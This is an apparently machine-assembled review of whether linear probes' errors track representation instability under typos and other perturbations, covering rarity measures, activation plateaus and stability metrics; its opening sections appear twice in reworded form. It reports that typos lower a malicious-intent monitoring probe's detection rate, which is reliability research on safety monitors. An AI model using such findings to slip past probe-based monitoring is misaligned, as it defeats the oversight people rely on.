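# Does sensitivity to input noise predict the errors of linear probes? Perturbation tests, word rarity and the reliability of language-model representations

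## What is a linear probe, and why test it with noisy inputs?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property can be grammatical (is this word a noun?), factual (is this statement true?) or practical (is this user trying to misuse the system?). Researchers train the probe after the model's own training has ended, without changing the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) dates the first such studies of language to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image models a year later. Researchers first used probes to find out what networks had learned. Probes are now also used for monitoring, so their mistakes matter to more people than the researchers who train them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026),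 for example, compares several designs for Google's models.

People make typing errors when they write to a language model, and those errors affect the vectors that a probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "What is the capital of France?" and then asked again with "Crance" in place of "France". The model guessed that the user meant France and answered Paris, but the vector at the end of the question, which a probe would read, had turned by 44.2°. The vectors of different prompts lay 34.6° apart in the same model. One wrong letter therefore turned the vector about as far as a change of subject would, though the comparison is rough because the 34.6° figure comes from longer prompts.

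If a one-letter typo greatly changes an input's representation, that may be a sign that the probe is unreliable on that input even without the typo. But the change may only reflect how rare the input's words are, in which case checking word frequency would be a simpler test.

### From text to hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Splitting text into tokens is called tokenization. A common word is often one token, while a rare word is often several. A typo can also break a common word into several tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token, and its misspelling "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg".

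The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step out as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the vector at each position separately. A token's representation, also called its activation or hidden state, is the vector at that token after a given layer. Because of attention, the representation of the last token in a question depends on the earlier words, including any mistyped ones.

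A typo changes a representation less as distance from the typo increases. David and colleagues found that, across three models, the representation turned by an average of 43° to 56° at the mistyped token. Ten tokens later, a single wrong letter turned the representation in Llama's last layer by only 4.7°. The question about France is short, so its typo is close to where the probe reads the representation. Any claim that a representation is unstable therefore needs to specify the layer and token.

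### How a probe turns a vector into a prediction

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, stores the representation from a chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the stored representations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case, in which Bürger and colleagues collected activations while models processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to predict from them whether each statement was true. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers gave the best predictions.

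The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the representation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. A logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that give the correct labels high probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes this as minimising the average of −log p(correct label), plus a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from memorising its examples.

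The probe's output is "yes" if the score s is above a threshold, usually 0, and "no" if it is below. With a threshold of 0, the points where s = 0 form a flat surface called the decision boundary. An input's margin is the distance from its representation to that surface, which equals |s| divided by the length of w.

The direction in which h moves can matter more than the distance, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and h = (2, 1). The score is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the verdict is "yes", with a margin of about 0.22. Moving h to (4, 2), a distance of about 2.2, leaves the score at 0.5. Moving h from (2, 1) to (2, 1.3), a distance of only 0.3, lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the verdict.

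The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features, such as truth, as directions. It holds for some features and fails for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at classifying the stone on a square as black or white, but on the same model they reached 99% when the feature was redefined as whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

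A probe error is a wrong prediction by a particular probe about a particular property. It does not show that the model lacks the information. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that a classifier can recover the property from the representation, not that the model ever uses it.

### Movement, flips and mistakes

An unstable representation, a changed probe prediction, a wrong probe prediction and a wrong answer by the model can each occur without the others, but discussions of noisy inputs tend to conflate them.

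A perturbation is a small change to the text, its embeddings or an internal activation that should not change the correct label. Instability is how far a representation moves under a perturbation. There are several ways to measure it, including the angle between the original and perturbed representations.

A perturbation shifts the probe's score by w·(h′ − h), where h′ is the representation after the perturbation, so only movement along w can change the prediction. David and colleagues give an upper limit on this shift. If a vector of length R keeps its length and turns by an angle θ, it moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), and the score can change by at most that distance times the length of w. For "Crance", the distance is about three quarters of the vector's length. In practice, the score often changes by much less than the limit. When the same researchers added a handful of small typing errors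 to each message, the median change in score among malicious messages was about zero, but one message in twenty lost 0.49 or more on the probe's scale from 0 to 1.

A typo that changes a probe's prediction may correct a mistake, and a probe can also be wrong on text without typos. David and colleagues also trained probes to detect malicious intent on 28 of their 29 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. On APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations about using software tools, every design they tried scored below 3% because the probes flagged nearly all of it as malicious. Such mistakes come from a mismatch between training data and new data, and can occur even when the representation is stable. They seem to me the hardest errors for a perturbation test to catch.

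## What is a linear probe, and why test it with noisy inputs?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property can be grammatical (is this word a noun?), factual (is this statement true?) or practical (is this user trying to misuse the system?). Researchers train the probe after the model's own training has ended, without changing the model. Perhaps the first such studies of language appeared in 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image models a year later. Researchers first used probes to find out what networks had learned. They now also use them to monitor models, so a probe's mistakes matter to more people than the researcher who trained it. *Building Production-Ready Probes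 For Gemini* (2026), for example, compares several designs for Google's models.

People make typing errors, and those errors can change the vector of numbers that a probe reads. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "What is the capital of France?" and then asked again with "Crance" in place of "France". The model treated "Crance" as a likely misspelling of "France" and answered Paris, but the vector at the end of the question, where a probe would take its reading, had turned by 44.2°. The vectors of different prompts lay 34.6° apart in the same model, so one wrong letter may have moved the vector at least as far as a change of subject would. This comparison is rough because the 34.6° figure comes from longer prompts.

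If changing one letter of an input greatly changes its representation, the probe may be unreliable on that input even without the typo. Sensitivity to typos could then help predict the probe's errors. But the large change may only reflect how rare the input's words are, in which case it would be simpler to measure word frequency.

### From text to hidden states

Tokenization splits text into tokens, the units from a fixed vocabulary that a language model processes. A common word is often one token and a rare word several, but a typo can also split a common word. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, while the misspelling "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg".

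The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, each layer adds to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as a sum:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms each position separately. The vector at a given token after a given layer is that token's representation, also called its "activation" or "hidden state". Because of attention, the representation of the last token in a question depends on the earlier words, including any that are mistyped.

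How much a typo changes a representation depends on the distance from the typo. David and colleagues found that representations rotated by an average of 43° to 56° at the mistyped token itself, across three models. Ten tokens later, a single wrong letter rotated the representation in Llama's last layer by only 4.7°. The question about France is short, so its typo is close to the token where the representation is read. Any claim that a representation is unstable therefore needs to specify the layer and token.

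### How a probe turns a vector into a prediction

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, stores the representation from a chosen layer and token, and fits a classifier that predicts the labels from the representations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical case. Bürger and colleagues collected activations while models processed true and false statements, then trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether each statement was true. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers gave the best predictions.

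The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the representation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. A logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the w and b that give the correct labels high probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) writes this as minimising the average of −log p(correct label), plus a penalty on large weights.

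The probe then turns the score s into an answer using a threshold, usually 0, so that positive scores mean "yes" and negative scores mean "no". With this threshold, the points where s = 0 form a flat surface called the decision boundary. An input's margin is the distance from its representation to that boundary, which equals |s| divided by the length of w.

The direction in which h moves can matter more than the distance, as a two-dimensional example shows. With w = (1, −2), b = 0.5 and h = (2, 1), the score is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the verdict is "yes", with a margin of about 0.22. Moving h to (4, 2), a distance of about 2.2, leaves the score at 0.5. Moving it instead from (2, 1) to (2, 1.3), a distance of only 0.3, lowers the score to −0.1 and flips the verdict.

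The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features, such as truth, as directions. It holds for some features and fails for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that such a claim is definite only when it specifies the model, location, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, linear probes on a small model trained on the board game Othello were 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones. Probes on the same model reached 99% when the only change was to define the property as "my" stones versus "your" stones.

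A probe error is a wrong prediction by a particular probe about a particular property. It does not show that the model lacks the information. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy shows only that a classifier can recover the property from the representation, not that the model ever uses it.

### Movement, flips and mistakes

An unstable representation, a changed probe prediction, a wrong probe prediction and a wrong answer by the model are easy to confuse, but one often occurs without another.

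A perturbation is a small change to the text, its embeddings or an internal activation that should not change the correct label. Instability is how far a representation moves under a perturbation. It can be measured in several ways, such as by the angle between the original and perturbed representations.

Perturbing the input changes the probe's score by w·(h′ − h), where h′ is the representation after the perturbation, so only movement along w can affect the prediction. David and colleagues use an upper bound on this change. If a vector of length R keeps its length and turns by an angle θ, it moves a distance of 2R·sin(θ/2), and the score can change by at most that distance times the length of w. For "Crance", the distance is about three quarters of the vector's own length. That is a large movement, but many scores barely change. When the researchers put about three small typing errors into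 each message, the median change in score among malicious messages was roughly zero, while one message in twenty lost 0.49 or more on the probe's scale from 0 to 1.

A typo can change a probe's prediction from wrong to right, so a changed prediction is not always an error. A probe can also be badly wrong on text without typos. David and colleagues also trained probes to detect malicious intent on all but one of their 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out. On APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations about using software tools, every design they tried scored below 3% because the probes flagged nearly all of the conversations as malicious. Such mistakes can occur even when the representation is stable, so a perturbation test could easily miss them.

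A linear probe can be right where the model's own answer is wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time and scored exactly 50%, because half of the conclusions did follow. A linear probe on its hidden states got 89.8% right when tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could recover the correct result of a sum where the model had printed a wrong one, although the probes may have learned to do the arithmetic themselves. Conversely, the typing errors in David and colleagues' test made their probe miss some cases it had detected before, but left 82% of Llama's responses equivalent to the originals, as judged by a second model.

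### Scoring a ranking

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many studies report AUROC (often just called AUC) instead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it, for a probe that predicts correct answers, as the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

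A classifier can have a good AUROC but terrible accuracy. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the gap between the model's internal scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every gap fell on the YES side of the threshold, so accuracy was only 50%, and one fitted correction to the threshold raised it to 81%. A high AUROC can also hide a drop in detection at low false-alarm rates. Typing errors lowered the AUROC of David and colleagues' probe only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious messages it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

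AUROC can also measure how well instability predicts a probe's mistakes. The inputs the probe gets wrong are the positive cases, and instability is the score. A value of 0.5 would mean that instability predicts mistakes no better than chance.

When both quantities vary by degree, researchers often use a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to +1 (identical). If five words have the same order by rarity and by instability, the correlation is +1. Villuri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between accuracy and the displacement of the threshold across 90 combinations of model and prompt, meaning that accuracy tended to be lower when the threshold was further off.

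### What counts as rare

Rarity is how seldom a word or statement occurs in a model's training text. The direct way to measure it is to count occurrences, but most developers do not release that text, so outsiders need indirect measures.

The number of tokens a word takes up can substitute for a direct measure of its rarity. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), "Ostriches" takes four tokens, and models generally did better on texts in which no word was split. The measure is crude, since "bury" takes two tokens in the same paper but is not a rare word.

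Perplexity uses the model's own expectations. For a text of N tokens it is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

and higher values mean less expected text. A two-token text whose tokens get probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each had got 1/4. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compared perplexity with actual counts for OLMo, a model with public training data. Across altered versions of a set of true and false statements, the two had a correlation of −0.69. That is a respectable substitute and no more.

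Typos complicate this because they add rarity as well as noise. *TokSuite* (2025) notes that changing a single character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. A study that measures perplexity only after adding the typos therefore mixes the rarity of the original word with the rarity that the typos add.

### The claim

The idea that noise sensitivity reveals unreliable readings has three parts:

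1. The inputs whose representations move most under small perturbations are the inputs a linear probe tends to get wrong.
2. Rare words have less stable representations than common words.
3. A perturbation test can therefore serve as a check on how far to trust a probe's reading.

The statement about rare words could support or undercut the idea. If rare words are both unstable and hard to classify, instability may predict error only because it indicates rarity. Earlier work gives some reason to suspect this. One study surveyed by Lee and colleagues found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but none for relations whose terms rarely do, such as company and chief executive. Barez and colleagues add that word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a grammar probe may rely on frequency even if no one intended it to.

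Two studies come close to parts of the claim. Haller and colleagues found that probes separated true from false statements less well as typos and other alterations raised perplexity, even for questions the model answered correctly in their original form. But they compared whole datasets and retrained the probes on each altered version, so their result does not show which individual inputs a fixed probe will misclassify. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose stability tests as a complement to accuracy benchmarks. They changed which statements counted as true, and found that treating claims about invented entities as true generally unsettled models' judgments more than treating claims from well-known fiction as true. This result concerns familiarity and stability, but the test relabelled statements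 rather than adding noise, such as typos, to their text.

The claim is attractive because measuring instability requires no labels. Measuring a probe's error rate on new text requires the right answer for each item, and finding it may mean checking a fact or judging a stranger's intent. An operator can measure instability just by altering the text slightly, running the model again and comparing the vectors. A monitor could do this for each message as it arrives, before anyone knows whether the probe was right.

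## How is the instability of a representation measured?

The measured instability of a representation depends on what the researcher disturbs and how they compare the results. For example, one researcher might misspell a word and report the angle between the last token's original and new representations. Another might add random numbers to a vector halfway through the model and report how much the output changed. Both may call the result "robustness", but an input that is more stable than another by one measure can be less stable by the other.

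### What to disturb

The most realistic perturbations change the text. Character edits drop, swap or replace letters, producing the kind of typos that models regularly receive. But an edit can also change the number of tokens, so the representations after a typo may not line up one for one with the originals. Comparing only the last token of the input avoids most of this problem, provided the typo is not in that token.

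Word dropout deletes words at random, and word replacement substitutes other words. A user could send either kind of text, though few people would write a sentence with a random dictionary word in the middle. A bigger problem is that these edits can change the correct label. Deleting "not" from "Paris is not in Spain" makes a true statement false, so a truth probe that changes its prediction is correct. A paraphrase produces natural text and should keep the meaning, but it changes many tokens at once, and someone has to check that the meaning is the same.

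Gaussian noise on the input embeddings adds a random number, usually a small one, to every coordinate of a token's embedding. The noisy vector will almost certainly match no token's embedding, so nobody could produce it by typing text. But embedding noise lets researchers control the size of the disturbance, which is why Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, chose it over changes to the text.

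Noise added to a hidden layer can move the hidden vector further from those that text produces than input noise can. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) explains why, using image classifiers. A small change ε to the input changes a hidden layer by about J·ε, where the Jacobian J lists how fast each hidden coordinate responds to each input coordinate. Input noise can therefore push the hidden vector only in the directions that J allows, while noise on the hidden layer can push it in any direction.

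Their results depended on whether they added noise to the input or to a hidden layer. They trained classifiers on data with increasing shares of random labels and measured each image's "escape noise", the smallest noise level that changes the original prediction in at least half of the noisy runs. As the share of random labels rose, average escape noise fell steadily with hidden-layer noise but showed no consistent trend with input noise.

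Language models also seem to process artificial hidden vectors differently from real ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real representations. They then measured how much each vector's length grew as it passed through the model. At the best layers, this growth separated real vectors from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, depending on the model. A real vector with a little noise added may be harder to detect than these wholly artificial ones. Still, results from hidden-layer noise do not necessarily apply to typos.

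### Measures of movement

Let h be the original representation and h′ the perturbed one, and write |h| for the length of h. Four measures compare the vectors directly:

- **Angle and cosine distance.** The cosine of the angle θ is cos θ = h·h′ / (|h| |h′|), and the cosine distance is 1 − cos θ.
- **Relative Euclidean distance.** This is |h′ − h| / |h|, the distance moved as a fraction of the original length.
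- **Spearman correlation of coordinates.** Rank the n coordinates of each vector from smallest to largest and let d be the difference in rank for each coordinate. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).
- **Nearest-neighbour overlap.** Find the k reference inputs closest to h and the k closest to h′. The overlap is the number that appear in both sets, divided by k.

Two more measures need a probe and several perturbed copies of the input:

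- **Variance of the probe score.** For m copies with scores s₁ to sₘ and mean s̄, this is (1/m)·Σ(sⱼ − s̄)².
- **Flip rate.** This is the number of copies whose verdict differs from the verdict on the original, divided by m.

A made-up example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. Input A has the representation (4, 2, 1, −2), and its perturbed copy has (4, 1, 2, −2), with the second and third coordinates swapped. Input B has (2, 4, −2, 1), and its perturbed copy has (3, 6, −3, 1.5), which points in the same direction but is 1.5 times as long. Both original representations have length 5. The neighbour overlap is calculated with k = 2 and three reference inputs, whose representations are (4, 2, 0, −2), (5, 2, 1, −2) and (4, 0, 2, −2).

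Let the probe have w = (0, 1, −1, 0) and b = 0. It scores A at 1 and B at 6, so both verdicts are "yes". Suppose that five perturbed copies of A, including the one above, score −1, −1, 1, 2 and 4, and that five copies of B score 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10.

| Measure | Input A | Input B | Less stable input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 16.3° | 0° | A |
| Cosine distance | 0.04 | 0 | A |
| Relative distance | 0.28 | 0.50 | B |
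| Spearman correlation | 0.8 | 1 | A |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Variance of probe score | 3.6 | 5.2 | B |
| Flip rate | 40% | 0% | A |

B moves almost twice as far as A, but its direction does not change. B's probe scores also vary more, yet none of its copies changes the verdict because B starts much further from the threshold. The flip rate therefore depends on both how much the score moves and how far it started from the threshold.

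Jaca and colleagues point out that such spaces have no standard distance, and they used several. For a probe, the choice between angle and distance matters because scaling the vector h scales w·h by the same factor. Cosine distance is unaffected by this scaling, and a few very large coordinates can dominate it. When many coordinates are nearly equal, a tiny amount of noise can reorder them, and the rank correlation gives those changes the same weight as a reordering of widely separated values.

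### Giving a distance a scale

Whether a movement of 40 units is large depends on how far apart representations normally are. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reports a typical distance of about 50 between two vectors near the start of GPT-2 small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports a mean distance of 81.59 at layer 6 of the same model. A movement of 40 would cover about 80% of the typical distance in the early layer but only 49% at layer 6. The two studies used texts of different lengths, which may explain part of the gap. The scale is therefore best computed on the same layer and the same kind of input as the test.

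When a perturbation moves an input towards a particular other input, the two originals can supply the scale. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025) uses

d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

where A and B are the model's outputs for two prompts and x is the output for a blend of them. The value is 0 at A and 1 at B.

Studies also need to report the size of the perturbation. Some divide the movement of the output by that size, which can be very misleading when the perturbation is tiny. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) did this with perturbations so small that the computer's rounding usually erased them. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of harmful prompts, the median instability was exactly 0 and the mean was 3.78 million, although the model's final vector never moved more than about 0.0001 from its starting point. Most perturbations had no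 effect, but a few caused a small jump, and dividing that jump by the perturbation's tiny size gave an enormous number.

The same researchers found that the direction of a perturbation mattered at a size of 0.1 but hardly at all at 10⁻¹⁰, where rounding errors dominated. A perturbation test at the smaller size would therefore mostly measure rounding error.

Comparisons between models also need a clean-text baseline. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four sizes of GPT-2 with two small Qwen2.5 models using negative log-likelihood (NLL), the logarithm of perplexity. After random replacement of 5% of tokens, NLL was 0.438 higher for the GPT-2 models than for the Qwen models. The gap was 0.592 on clean text, so the perturbation raised NLL less in GPT-2. Even with this baseline, the comparison is rough because the two families split text into different tokens.

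### Six text perturbations compared

The main purpose of Chan and colleagues was to see whether different kinds of text damage have different effects inside a model. They took 300 passages from Wikipedia and damaged them in six ways:

- replacing characters at random
- replacing characters with their neighbours on the keyboard
- replacing tokens at random
- replacing words at random
- replacing words with synonyms
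- shuffling the tokens within a window

Output divergence was measured alongside NLL. It is the number of edits needed to turn one generated continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

The two output measures rank the perturbations differently. Replacing 30% of characters at random gave GPT-2 small an output divergence of 0.883 and an NLL of 7.21, while replacing 30% of tokens gave a lower divergence (0.577) but a higher NLL (8.57). Raising the share of random characters from 30% to 50% increased the divergence to 0.932 but lowered the NLL to 6.73, perhaps because stray characters become easier to predict once a text is full of them. A researcher who looked only at NLL would therefore conclude that replacing 50% of characters did less damage than replacing 30%.

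To compare hidden states, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). It takes two tables of vectors, with one row per token, and subtracts each column's mean. Calling the resulting tables X and Y,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the tokens have kept the same pattern of similarities to each other. Random characters and keyboard typos gave the lowest values, while shuffled text stayed fairly close to the original.

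That ranking is hard to interpret. Only token replacement and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed. For the other four perturbations, the researchers cut both texts to 128 tokens, which makes the tables the same size but may pair one word's vector with another's. Some of the apparent damage from typos is therefore misalignment, as they acknowledge. CKA also gives one number for a whole passage, so it can't be used to tell which token's representation changed. The researchers trained no probes.

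Their last experiment compared random token replacements with HotFlip, a method that picks replacement tokens to raise the NLL as much as possible, at the same positions. At a 30% replacement rate, HotFlip raised GPT-2 small's NLL to 11.03, while random replacements raised it to 8.52. HotFlip was more damaging in all six models at both rates tested. An average over random replacements can therefore hide an input's sensitivity to a few particular ones.

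### What the layers do to noise

Jaca and colleagues added small random vectors to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and tracked the resulting difference from layer to layer. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. A probe on a middle layer would therefore receive more of this noise than a probe near the start.

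Their analysis attributes the growth to attention and the MLP, both of which can enlarge small differences. Normalization rescales each vector before attention and the MLP process it. This counteracts the growth by removing the part of a difference that points along the vector and dividing the rest by a number proportional to the vector's length. But each layer adds its results to the unnormalized vector, so the disturbance persists from one layer to the next.

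A model with sensitive layers is not necessarily sensitive as a whole. If each of six layers doubled noise in the same direction, the noise would grow 64-fold. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports much less growth in two small Pythia models, whose developers released copies from different stages of training. Individual layers became more sensitive during training, but the directions that one layer stretched most became less and less aligned with those that the next layer stretched most, so the whole model stretched noise only moderately. Whether this holds for large models is an open question.

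A disturbance also changes direction, which matters more for a linear probe. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) describes an experiment that made the same kind of edit to OpenAI's GPT-OSS at layer 8, 9 or 10. At layer 10, the three disturbances had similar sizes, between 2.5% and 3.5% of the vector's length, but their directions differed. Compared with the direct edit at layer 10, the disturbance from layer 9 had a cosine similarity of 0.81, and the one from layer 8 had a cosine similarity of 0.65, an angle of about 49°.

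### Activation plateaus

For very small noise, Jaca and colleagues found that doubling the disturbance at the embedding roughly doubled the resulting disturbance in the middle layers. The effects of larger disturbances can be far from proportional. Heimersheim and Mendel took representations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, rotated them in random directions without changing their length, and recorded how the next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When the starting point was an artificial random vector, they began to change almost immediately. The region around a real representation where the probabilities barely change is called an activation plateau.

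The 2025 study of how plateaus emerge used pairs of prompts that differed only in their last token. Its experiments replaced an early representation in GPT-2 Large with a blend of the two prompts' representations. As the blend shifted from the first prompt towards the second, the output for some pairs stayed close to that of the first prompt for much of the way, then switched abruptly to that of the second. For other pairs, the output changed fairly steadily, with no plateau. Where plateaus occurred, they became flatter and their edges sharper with each additional layer.

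*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* also attributes the plateaus to the model's MLPs. Holding the MLP outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. Plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of the model without normalization. This is evidence that normalization isn't essential, but that version was made by modifying a model that originally had normalization, so other parts of the model may now do what normalization did.

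Plateaus seem to result from training. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that models with random weights have no stable regions, and that the boundaries between regions sharpen with more training and in larger models. Dissimilar prompts lie in different regions.

Equal amounts of noise can therefore have very unequal effects in a test of instability. A large rotation may have little effect on an input in the middle of a plateau, while a small rotation may greatly affect an input near an edge. A measurement at a late layer will partly reflect how close the input was to an edge. But the edge separates different outputs of the language model, and a probe's decision boundary may not lie in the same place.

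### Error correction and sensitive directions

One explanation for plateaus is error correction. Many researchers think that language models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. In superposition, feature directions overlap slightly, so each active feature produces a little unwanted signal along the others. The model would need to suppress these unwanted signals while still responding to the real ones. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along a feature's direction than in an arbitrary direction.

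Later work weakened the first evidence for this prediction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that pushing a representation towards another real representation changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random one. But pushing towards another vector also subtracts part of the original. When Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed along the difference between two unrelated vectors, real and covariance-matched random vectors had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its result. Lee and Heimersheim also found that noise spread equally over all directions, the most common kind of Gaussian noise, had less effect than covariance-matched noise, so it probably makes models look more robust than they are.

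Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a better test. They built candidate feature directions by averaging the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an early representation a by an angle α towards a direction d:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d⊥ / |d⊥|

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a, and the formula doesn't change the length of a. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which the second-to-last layer's activations change by more than a set threshold.

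The test compares single directions with mixtures of two. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two directions separately, and let α be the angle for a mixture, where φ sets the proportions. The researchers looked for the exponent p that best fits

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, neither direction is special compared with their mixtures. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger perturbation than either direction alone, as error correction predicts.

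The median p was 2.30 for the directions built from matched prompts, and close to 2 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts. The matched-prompt result held in six models, and p fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the candidates.

The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions mixed evenly, the equation gives sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁. With p = 2.3, the mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a single direction. The candidate directions may only approximate the model's true features, which would make the measured effect too small. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features.

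Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that, besides error correction, plateaus could reflect some other kind of learned robustness or a mechanism that returns stray vectors to the region where real ones lie. Finlayson and colleagues found that artificial vectors inserted into a model came to behave more like real ones as they passed through further layers, which is compatible with either alternative.

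Individual directions differ in sensitivity by much more than 5%. In the 2026 study, the model was up to about 70 times as sensitive to pushes along the most responsive directions as along the least responsive, measured by changes in the next-token probabilities. A few random pushes may therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds along a particular probe's w.

### The Token Constraint Bound

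All the measures so far require at least one perturbed run. The Token Constraint Bound, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose, estimates from a single run how much disturbance a model's next-token prediction can withstand. A language model has an output vector uᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary, and it computes the token's score from the product of uᵢ with the final hidden state. If pᵢ is the resulting probability of token i, and μ = Σ pᵢuᵢ is the average output vector weighted by probability, the bound is

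δ = ε / √( Σ pᵢ² · |uᵢ − μ|² )

where ε is the largest change in the list of probabilities that the researcher is willing to tolerate. The formula comes from the Jacobian of the probabilities, so it treats their response as a straight line and is reliable only for small disturbances.

If there are only two tokens, their output vectors are a distance of 1 apart, and ε = 1, the bound simplifies to 1 / (√2 · p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of the tokens. In this case, a more confident prediction gets a higher score. The bound is about 2.8 when the tokens are equally likely, 7.9 when one has a probability of 0.9, and 71 when that probability is 0.99.

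A model can also get a high score when many tokens are about equally likely. Suppose that all the likely tokens have equal probability and that their output vectors are equally far from μ. A tie between 100 tokens then gets a bound about seven times as high as a tie between two, because each probability is small and can change only a little in absolute terms. Yet even a tiny perturbation could change which token ranks first. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to show how stable a model's top choice is.

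On 309 varied prompts, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with the "effective vocabulary size", 1/Σpᵢ², which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. On 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, that correlation was only 0.08, while the bound's correlation with the gap between the top two tokens' scores was 0.62. Anyone interpreting a high value therefore has to check whether the model is sure of one answer or undecided among many.

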